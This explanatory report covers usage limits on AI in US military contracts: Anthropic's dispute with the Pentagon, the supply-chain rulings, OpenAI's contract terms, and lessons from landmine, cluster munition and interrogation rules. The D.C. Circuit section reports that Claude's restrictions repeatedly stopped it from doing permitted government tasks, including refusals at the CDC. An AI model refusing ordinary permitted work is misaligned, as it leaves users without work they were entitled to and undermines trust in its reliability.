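A usage term is a customer's promise not to use a product for certain purposes. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limit on autonomous warfare was stricter than the government's own policy. Suppose the Army wanted Claude to choose targets for a drone swarm. Directive 3000.09 would allow that after two senior reviews, but the contract would forbid it even if the reviewers approved it.

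A safeguard written into a contract is hard to enforce. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits on that work were purely contractual. Anthropic could not block a forbidden use or see how the Pentagon used the model, so it would probably learn of a breach only from an insider or the press. It could then protest, stop supplying new models or sue. But a company that sues over a federal contract can generally win only money, not a court order to stop the breach. A civilian harmed by the breach usually could not enforce the contract, because they are not a party to it. The company can also agree to drop the limit to keep a customer.

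A usage term ends when the contract expires, both sides agree to remove the term, or one side ends the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's central AI office, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years from July 2025. After the designations of March 2026, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

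### From negotiation to exclusion

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then extended this demand to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

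Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but it would probably strengthen the objection to surveillance.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, exchanged draft terms by email from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and called their concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are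 hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. But the next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

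### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth issued two designations against Anthropic on 3 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that they rest on different legal authority. News reports often treat them as one "blacklist", which makes the later rulings look more contradictory than they are.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
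| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Both laws require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Letting the contract lapse and buying from another supplier would have been an obvious less intrusive measure.

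### The August ruling in California

In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim against those actions. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

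The Pentagon's case under that law rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence in court did not support this. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a future model before delivery.

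Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic went well beyond what the law allows. Government lawyers retreated from it in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law-firm summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The ruling protects Anthropic much better than it protects the two limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, so the department could stop buying Claude because of the limits as long as it did not also punish the company for its speech. A week after the ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the department was standing by the exclusion.

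### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In the court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-judge majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

The majority gave the word "manipulate" a broad dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control something skilfully. On that reading, a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without any bad motive if it restricts what its product does in a way that could deny the military the use of it. This reading is easier to support under the 2018 law than under section 3252, because the 2018 law refers to "any person" while section 3252 requires an adversary.

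The judges relied partly on past events, noting that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in a current overseas operation. Lin's account of similar events makes them look less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation arose from an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

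The majority's stronger point is that a future model might refuse something the previous one did. The Pentagon can test the model it has, but it must keep returning to the same supplier for new ones. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the AI of three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

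The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI, and that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough. The different wording of the two laws can explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about Hegseth's motive. A higher court may have to resolve the conflict over motive.

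Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This could discourage effective usage terms, because a company would have less to fear if it could not enforce its limits.

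On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of Congress's debates contradicts the majority's dictionary-based reading of the statute. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small.

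The section 4713 exclusion stands until the full court acts. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unconfirmed whether that appeal has resumed or the government has appealed the August judgment. Even a final victory for Anthropic in California would not lift the section 4713 designation.

### What OpenAI's contract limits

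OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published extracts from the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

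OpenAI's published contract with the Pentagon is looser than the company's red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes", and it forbids the Pentagon to use the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate levels of human judgment. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no current policy requires human control, and that the ban almost never applies. OpenAI could reply that "human control" is shorthand for the directive's standard, but then the ban would add little, because the Pentagon already has to meet that standard. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, mocked the company for "not-quite" prohibiting the uses it had promised to prevent.

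On 2 March OpenAI published extra wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The next day SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that the parties had not yet signed the revised text, and it is unconfirmed whether they signed it later. OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons.

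### Whether a date fixes the old standard

OpenAI said its contract with the Pentagon refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon's use of its models would have to meet the current standards even if those policies changed. If that is right, a company can use a contract to keep a directive's standards binding on the use of its models after the directive is rescinded.

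The contract cites the directive by date, as "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", only in a sentence that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date.

OpenAI's reading of the testing sentence is fairly strong. The parties had no need to add a date if they meant whichever version was current. The sentence also states the duty in its own words, so the duty might survive even if the Pentagon cancelled the directive. Against this, the sentence begins with "Per", which may mean only that it reports what the directive requires, and the date may only identify the document. The contract also cites the "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978", and hardly anyone would take that year to exclude all later amendments.

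OpenAI's reading is much weaker for the limit on weapons. If the parties dated one reference and left another undated, the natural inference is that the undated one follows policy as it changes. If the overdue rewrite of the directive drops both the tests in realistic conditions and the requirement for human judgment, OpenAI could plausibly still insist on the tests, perhaps even if the Barrier Removal Board had waived them inside the Pentagon. But it would struggle to insist on the old standard of human judgment.

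The disagreement will remain hypothetical until the new directive appears, and whether the Pentagon shares OpenAI's reading is unconfirmed. A fixed date would also bind only the two parties, who could agree to change it. If the Pentagon broke the contract, OpenAI's stated remedy is to terminate it, which OpenAI might be reluctant to do over one weapon. A better clause would attach the date to the weapons limit and copy the required standard into the contract.

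Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, running and updating its own safety filters, and involving staff with security clearances in the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but Bondar and Mande of CSIS point out that software on a distant server can assign targets to drones that are still connected. OpenAI's filters or staff would have to detect and stop that use. They have a chance to do so, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

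### The vendor terms in NSPM-11

OpenAI's technical controls may conflict with NSPM-11, the memorandum that Trump signed three months later. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

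It is unclear whether the last phrase qualifies every item on that list or only modifications. If it qualifies every item, a company may keep a filter that blocks some requests, provided the government knows about it and approves. If it qualifies only modifications, a company may not have the power to block use at all. The first reading seems more sensible, since agencies presumably want some filters, such as those that stop a model from leaking secrets. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to change its controls.

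The rule is less of a problem for a limit that exists only in the contract, because a company with no access to an installed model has no technical power to disable it. But a lawyer could argue that a right to cut off supply when the customer breaks the terms is also a power to prevent use.

The memorandum's main sanction is to end the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even where such a company is only a subcontractor. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal is not enough, but the White House does not specify how many refusals are, or provide for a hearing before a contract is ended. Agencies can make exceptions for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing information about threats. A company that declines the terms before signing loses the sale but has no contract to terminate.

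These terms may also outlast the memorandum. A later President could easily rescind NSPM-11, but clauses already in agency contracts would remain until the parties renegotiated them.

### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving limits to elected officials is about accountability, since voters can remove a President who uses force badly but not the head of an AI company. A commander who relies on five vendors might also have to follow five sets of rules, all written by people who know nothing about the operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies an essential system and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it. The D.C. Circuit's majority had a similar concern, warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"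 and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The case for the vendor is that the company that trained a model has seen many of its failures, and may reasonably refuse to supply it for a task where those failures could kill the wrong people. Amodei said in his February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, a usage term is not a veto over an operation, because the Pentagon can use a different tool.

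Despite the insults of February, both positions allow a company to refuse and the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. They differ over what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Choosing another supplier already means excluding the company's model from military systems. Banning military contractors from doing any business with the company goes further, and the threat of such a ban could stop the next company from admitting that its model is unsafe for some task.

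The Pentagon's argument is strongest against limits that a vendor can apply or reinterpret during an operation. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Commanders could not plan around that requirement. A fixed term is easier to accept because planners know about it in advance.

The appeal to elected officials also has a gap, because "any lawful use" leaves the limits to Congress as well as the President, and Congress has so far prohibited very little. But vendors cannot fill that gap for long if the Pentagon can replace them. Anthropic's refusal kept its own limits in place, but the next day the Pentagon agreed to looser ones with OpenAI.

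## Earlier military restrictions: cluster munitions, landmines and interrogation

The United States has governed cluster munitions, landmines and interrogation through both policy and statute, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of the two. Every President since Bill Clinton has rewritten the policy on landmines, and the Pentagon dropped its main limit on cluster munitions before it took effect. The statutes lasted longer, but Presidents have repeatedly waived the law on cluster munition exports, and the law on landmine exports may have lapsed. A 2015 law on interrogation is the firmest of these rules, because it allows only the methods in a published manual and has no waiver.

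### A cluster munition ban that never took effect

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies want cluster munitions because one shell can hit a whole column of vehicles. But some bomblets fail to explode when they land and can kill a farmer or a child decades later.

In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy to reduce the danger from unexploded bomblets. The policy, described in the Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), barred the military from using cluster munitions after 2018 if they left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, using less reliable types required approval from a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run American operations in a region. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster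 Munitions* (2019) described the 1 per cent requirement as "unwaiverable".

The Army acted almost at once, deciding in December 2008 to stop buying a guided-rocket warhead because up to 5 per cent of its bomblets were duds. The Obama administration kept the policy, but Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before its ban was due to begin. He wrote in his memorandum that tight budgets had left too little money for replacements and that adversaries had become more capable. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) describes the change as an indefinite delay.

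Gates's policy allowed no waivers of its 1 per cent requirement, but Shanahan, as deputy secretary, could replace the whole policy. Under his replacement, commanders can go on approving the older cluster munitions until the Pentagon has enough better ones. It sets no deadline, so an arrangement that Gates had meant to last ten years became indefinite.

The standard still applies in part, because new cluster munitions must either meet it or have "advanced features" that make duds less dangerous. The second option is easier to satisfy because it sets no numerical limit.

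Congress had a chance to prevent this. The Arms Control Association notes that Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill on cluster munitions in April 2017, but the bill did not become law.

It is harder to show that the policy changed how the military fought. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, American forces last used cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009. They had nearly stopped using them five years before Gates signed the policy, and they are not known to have resumed after Shanahan reversed it. Precision weapons and international disapproval probably explain more of this restraint than the policy does.

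The restraint may now be weakening. Basmaci and Chappell report in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, for a new cluster shell, the XM1208. The contract became public in February 2026. The Army has also looked for American factories able to make 30,000 such shells a year. The 2017 policy permits the purchase if the shell meets either of its conditions. In March 2026 the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) points out that this is not the Pentagon's official view.

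### What 1 per cent means in numbers

Some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while the specialists who clear battlefields have often reported 10 to 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The table applies three dud rates to real weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists the weapons in the first three rows and the last, which are part of a shipment that Türkiye wants to send to Ukraine.

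| Weapon | Bomblets | Duds at 1% | Duds at 5% | Duds at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One M509A1 artillery shell | 180 | 1.8 | 9 | 54 |
| One M26 rocket | 644 | 6.4 | 32 | 193 |
| One M39 missile | 950 | 9.5 | 48 | 285 |
| One XM1208 shell | 9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Whole Turkish shipment | 10,151,956 | About 101,500 | About 507,600 | About 3,045,600 |

The threshold limits the failure rate but not the number of duds, so a commander could obey the rule fully and still leave a dangerous field. A thousand M509A1 shells that just meet the standard leave about 1,800 duds, as many as a hundred shells that fail at ten times the permitted rate. If the Army bought and fired 30,000 XM1208 shells, a 1 per cent failure rate would leave 2,700 duds.

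The rule's main advantage is that engineers can test whether a weapon meets it. If 300 bomblets in a row explode, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a type with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass only about one time in twenty. No similar test exists for whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Even a numerical limit leaves room for argument. Bomblets fail to explode more often in mud, in trees and after decades in storage, so a type that meets the limit on a hard, flat test range may exceed it in combat. Congress addressed this in its export limit by applying the 1 per cent threshold "across the range of intended operational environments". But the same clause counts only bomblets that fail to explode "after arming", so a lawyer could argue that it excludes those whose fuzes never armed, although they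 still contain explosive.

### The export limit and how Presidents waive it

Congress put the 1 per cent standard for exports into the spending law that President Obama signed in December 2009, and it has repeated the limit every year since. The House-passed version for fiscal 2026 would bar military aid, export licences, sales and transfers for cluster munitions that don't meet the standard. The recipient would also have to agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians are known to be present or normally live. The only exception is for weapons being sent for disposal.

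Although Congress has to renew it every year, the limit has outlasted the Gates policy, which had the word "unwaiverable" in its favour.

The clause has no waiver of its own, but Presidents have relied on the one in section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. That section lets a President set aside other legal limits on aid and arms sales after determining that the transaction is vital to national security. The President must notify Congress but does not need its approval.

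A small sale to South Korea is an example. On 26 December 2025, Trump signed a memorandum letting the Secretary of State decide whether it was vital to sell South Korea up to $25.9 million of cluster munitions technology (White House, *Delegation of Authority Under Section 614(a)(2) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, 2026). If the Secretary decided it was, the sale could go ahead despite the yearly limit. Trump had signed a nearly identical memorandum for $6.8 million a week before his first term ended (White House, *Delegation of Authority Under Section 614(a)(2) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, 2021). He ordered the State Department to publish both in the Federal Register, so anyone can look up the country and the maximum amount.

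President Biden used the waiver on a much larger scale. In July 2023 he announced that Ukraine would receive cluster munitions as part of an $800 million package, and two Democrats, Senator Tim Kaine and Representative Barbara Lee, raised concerns within days (Reuters' *US congressional Democrats raise concerns on cluster bombs for Ukraine* (2023)). According to Human Rights Watch, his administration had made at least seven transfers by October 2024 and never disclosed the quantities. Representative Sara Jacobs has led attempts to restrict such transfers through NDAA amendments, according to Basmaci and Chappell.

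Biden had a reasonable case for sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. The country was short of ordinary artillery shells, Russia was already using cluster munitions there, and the Ukrainian government wanted them for use on its own land. Without an exception in the rule, Congress would have had to pass a new law during a war to allow the transfer. But the President alone judges what is "vital", so each President can decide how strictly to apply the test.

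The Turkish shipment may be the next use of the waiver. The State Department told Congress on 6 August 2026 that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine the weapons, part of a $256 million deal that also includes rocket launchers. Most of the shells are of a type the US military retired in 1994. It was not publicly known that month whether Trump had made the necessary determination. Congress can block the deal with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

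The limit has therefore kept its form and content, though it did not stop the largest transfers anyone has proposed. It still did more than a policy would have, because Biden had to make a formal determination and notify Congress, and the limit remained in place for the next buyer. Shanahan's memorandum, by contrast, removed the ban on use for every commander at once. The limit may also have discouraged requests that never became public.

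Section 614 could override a legal limit on exporting autonomous weapons, but not a law on the Pentagon's own, because it covers only aid and arms sales. To prevent that, drafters would have to state that section 614 does not apply to the export limit. The Senate committee's framework for autonomous weapons has a bigger gap of the same kind, because its passage on crises and war requires neither a determination nor a notice.

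### Landmine policy since 1996

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The main technical distinction is between persistent mines, which can stay dangerous indefinitely, and non-persistent mines, which destroy themselves after a set time or, if that fails, stop working when a battery or similar part runs down. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024).

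| Start | President | Main rule on antipersonnel mines | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Clinton | No persistent mines except in Korea | 7 years 9 months |
| February 2004 | George W. Bush | Persistent mines only in Korea until 2010, then nowhere | 10 years 4 months |
| June 2014 | Obama | No new mines and, from September, no use outside Korea | 5 years 7 months |
| 31 January 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere, if a combatant commander approves | Nearly 2 years 5 months |
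| 21 June 2022 | Biden | No use outside Korea, no production and no transfers | 3 years 5 months |
| 2 December 2025 | Trump | Much the same as in 2020, as an interim policy | Not known to have ended |

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans antipersonnel mines. Clinton declined to sign it because he wanted to keep mines in Korea, but in 1998 he set a goal of joining by 2006 if the military had alternatives by then. Bush dropped the goal. Obama revived it in 2014 and Biden again in 2022.

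Officials have also moved the policy between the White House and the Pentagon. Obama issued his as a presidential directive in 2016. Trump replaced it in 2020 with a policy that the Pentagon would oversee, according to the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*. Biden returned to a presidential memorandum, and the Pentagon took almost nine months to issue rules for carrying it out. In December 2025 Trump rescinded the memorandum and Hegseth rescinded the Pentagon's rules. Both documents had to be cancelled, but this made little difference because the President and the Secretary agreed.

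Hegseth's memorandum (Department of War, 2025) ordered a review of landmine policy within 90 days and set an interim policy until he signed a final one. He told the reviewers he expected the result to have no geographic limits and to leave decisions on use to combatant commanders, so the review had little left to decide on the main question. Commanders may approve mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", a phrase from the 2020 policy. They must tell the Secretary as soon as practicable after authorising use, but the policy does not mention telling Congress.

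The 90 days ended on 2 March 2026, and no final policy is publicly known. Amnesty International USA dates the first news report on the interim policy to 19 December, seventeen days after Hegseth signed it.

Bush's ban on using persistent mines anywhere after 2010 has lasted through all these reversals. Hegseth's interim policy keeps the ban and requires every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days, including mines laid by hand. That requirement is stricter than the Amended Mines Protocol, a treaty that binds the United States but requires self-destruction only for some kinds of mines.

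The ban on persistent mines restricts commanders little, since a mine that lasts 30 days is enough for most battles and does not endanger their own troops a year later. The rule limiting mine use to Korea restricts them more, and the two parties disagree about it. Obama introduced that limit, Trump removed it, Biden restored it and Trump removed it again. Directive 3000.09 has been more stable, but it also forbids nothing. If a directive banned some autonomous weapons outright, successive presidents might remove and restore the ban in the same way.

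### Whether landmine policy changed what the military did

American forces have used antipersonnel mines only once since the 1991 Gulf War. Just Security reports that the exception was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that special operations troops used it while waiting for a helicopter. The military therefore used almost no mines under both permissive and strict policies, so the written rule is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

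Pictures from Iran in March 2026 appeared to show American anti-tank mines of a kind dropped from aircraft, which would be their first known use since 1991. The Philadelphia Inquirer found no sign of antipersonnel mines among them. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch pointed out that the weapon system, GATOR, can scatter both kinds, and asked Hegseth what had happened and what the current policy was. Biden's policy covered only antipersonnel mines and would not have stopped the use of anti-tank mines, so the episode is weak evidence of what the 2025 reversal changed.

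The policies did affect the stockpile. In 2022 the United States had about 3 million antipersonnel mines, and Biden ordered the destruction of all those not needed for Korea. Hegseth now allows the services to destroy only mines that are unsafe or do not work. The number the military destroyed in between is unconfirmed. Any mines it did destroy are a lasting result of the cancelled policy, because a new Secretary would have to pay to replace them.

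Software does not offer the same chance. If the Pentagon deleted a program that let drones choose targets, a company or another office would probably still have a copy, which engineers could reinstall in an afternoon.

### The export moratorium of 1992

Congress restricted landmine exports before any President had a comprehensive policy on using the mines. In October 1992 it passed a measure, sponsored by Senator Leahy, that banned exports of antipersonnel mines for one year. It then passed several multiyear extensions of the ban. As of 2009 the United States had exported no such mines since 1992 (Common Dreams, 2009).

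The last easily traced extension of the landmine moratorium ran until October 2014, and it is unconfirmed whether a later law renewed it. The House-passed spending text for fiscal 2026 has a paragraph headed "Landmines and cluster munitions", but the part on landmines only lets the State Department give away mine-clearing equipment. If the moratorium lapsed, Congress may never have voted to end it.

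In November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would give Ukraine non-persistent antipersonnel mines, and it announced more in December. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) describes this as a change to Biden's own policy against such transfers. Officials called it a "limited exception", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. That description is consistent with policy being the only obstacle, but it does not prove that the moratorium had expired, because Biden could also have used section 614 to override it.

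The moratorium began as a one-year measure but still lasted at least 22 years, more than twice as long as any policy in the table. It was also easier to keep than a limit on use would have been, because a ban on exports does not take weapons away from American troops. Congress has never enacted a lasting ban on using landmines or cluster munitions. In 1996 it passed a one-year moratorium on using antipersonnel mines, to begin three years later, but repealed it before it took effect. On autonomous weapons too, Congress has so far chosen reporting requirements, which place very little burden on commanders.

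### From a presidential order on interrogation to a statute

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspects in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Torture was already a crime under a 1994 statute. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The government did much of what most people thought the statute prohibited, even though the statute was still in force.

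Congress responded in 2005 by banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and by limiting the Pentagon to the methods in the Army's field manual on interrogation. The field manual limit did not cover the CIA, and in early 2008 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have extended it to the agency.

On 22 January 2009, President Obama issued Executive Order 13491, which restricted every part of the government to the methods in *Army Field Manual 2-22.3* when questioning detainees in an armed conflict. He also ordered the CIA to close its prisons, told agencies to give the Red Cross access to detainees, and barred officials from relying on the Bush administration's legal opinions about interrogation. A later President could revoke all of these rules within a week of taking office.

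Congress codified the main restriction in section 1045 of the fiscal 2016 NDAA, which became law in November 2015. The amendment came from John McCain, a Republican who had been tortured as a prisoner in North Vietnam, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat who had led the Senate's investigation of the CIA programme. The Senate adopted it by 78 votes to 21.

Section 1045 is stronger than the laws before it in several ways. It limits interrogators to the methods listed in the manual, so any other method is illegal whether or not a lawyer would call it torture. It has no waiver for emergencies. The Pentagon can revise the manual, but it must publish changes 30 days before they take effect, and no revision may involve the use or threat of force. Congress also tied the rule to the manual in force when the law passed "or any similar successor". OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons has no comparable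 wording, so it is unclear whether the limit follows later changes in Pentagon policy.

The law has gaps. It exempts the FBI and other federal law enforcement agencies, which have their own rules. An appendix to the manual lets interrogators keep some prisoners apart from others and guarantees those prisoners only four hours of continuous sleep a night, which critics think could become abusive. Congress also did not codify Obama's order to close the CIA's prisons, so their closure remained a matter of policy.

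### Why the CIA programme did not return in 2017

During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". In his first week as President, newspapers published a draft executive order that would have revoked Obama's order. It would also have required officials to consider whether the CIA should resume interrogating terrorism suspects abroad, possibly in its own prisons, and whether the field manual should change. Trump's spokesman said the draft was not a White House document, and Trump never signed it.

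The law was partly responsible for this outcome. A new executive order could revoke an earlier one but not section 1045, which is probably why the drafters asked for reviews instead of authorising harsher methods. McCain replied to the draft that Trump could sign any orders he liked but "the law is the law". Rewriting the manual would not have made waterboarding legal, because the law also banned the use of force in interrogation. Trump would have needed a new statute, and many Republicans in the Senate had voted for the existing one.

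People inside the government mattered too. James Mattis, the new Defense Secretary, opposed torture. He and the CIA director, Mike Pompeo, had reportedly not seen the draft before it leaked. Pompeo had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would refuse an order to use methods outside the manual. On 27 January Trump said he still believed torture worked but would let Mattis decide. CIA officers also had reason to be cautious after years of investigations into the first programme.

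The prisons help to separate these explanations, because no statute clearly prohibited the CIA from reopening them, yet they stayed closed, and a later draft reportedly dropped the idea. Opposition from officials and allies must have been the main reason. Both the law and this opposition stood in the way of the interrogation methods, so the events of 2017 cannot show whether the law alone would have been enough.

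The two barriers also supported each other. Pompeo could promise the Senate that he would follow the law because there was a clear law to follow. But a law like this works only if officials are willing to cite it. In 2002 the lawyers in charge sought and found a way around the statute.

In January 2018, Trump revoked another of Obama's orders to keep the prison at Guantánamo Bay open, but he did not change the interrogation order. Whether he has changed it in his second term is unconfirmed.

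### Why autonomy is harder to regulate

These older rules concern objects and acts that people can identify. Whether a shell scatters bomblets or an interrogator uses a listed method is a yes-or-no question. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and evidence of it is harder to find.

| Rule | What an investigator must establish | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1% of bomblets unexploded | How many failed | Duds on the ground and test results |
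| Landmines destroy themselves within 30 days | Whether the mine has a timer and whether it works | The mine itself |
| Only the interrogation methods in the manual | What the interrogator did | Detainees' accounts, records and Red Cross visits |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | What a person knew and decided before the weapon attacked | Software logs, if engineers kept them |

The mines in Iran came to light because people photographed them near villages. Photographs could not have exposed a breach of Directive 3000.09 in the same way, because a drone's wreckage can look exactly the same whether the drone or a soldier chose the target. The Senate committee's proposal to make the military keep records of how each weapon selected its targets would partly solve this, although the military would hold the records.

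A cluster shell also stays a cluster shell, whereas new settings or software can make a drone autonomous after it has passed inspection.

The United States has not joined the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, but many of the allies it fights alongside are among the 112 countries that have joined the one on cluster munitions. American forces therefore have reason to avoid weapons that their partners cannot help them use or move. No comparable treaty covers autonomous weapons, so a President who loosened the rules on them would probably meet less resistance from allies.

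Landmines are the closest comparison, even though they have no AI. Once armed, a mine attacks whoever sets it off with no further action by an operator. Read literally, the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapon nearly fits mines, but the directive excludes them by name. The landmine policies limited where soldiers could lay mines and how long the mines could stay active, without defining how much human judgment a mine should allow.

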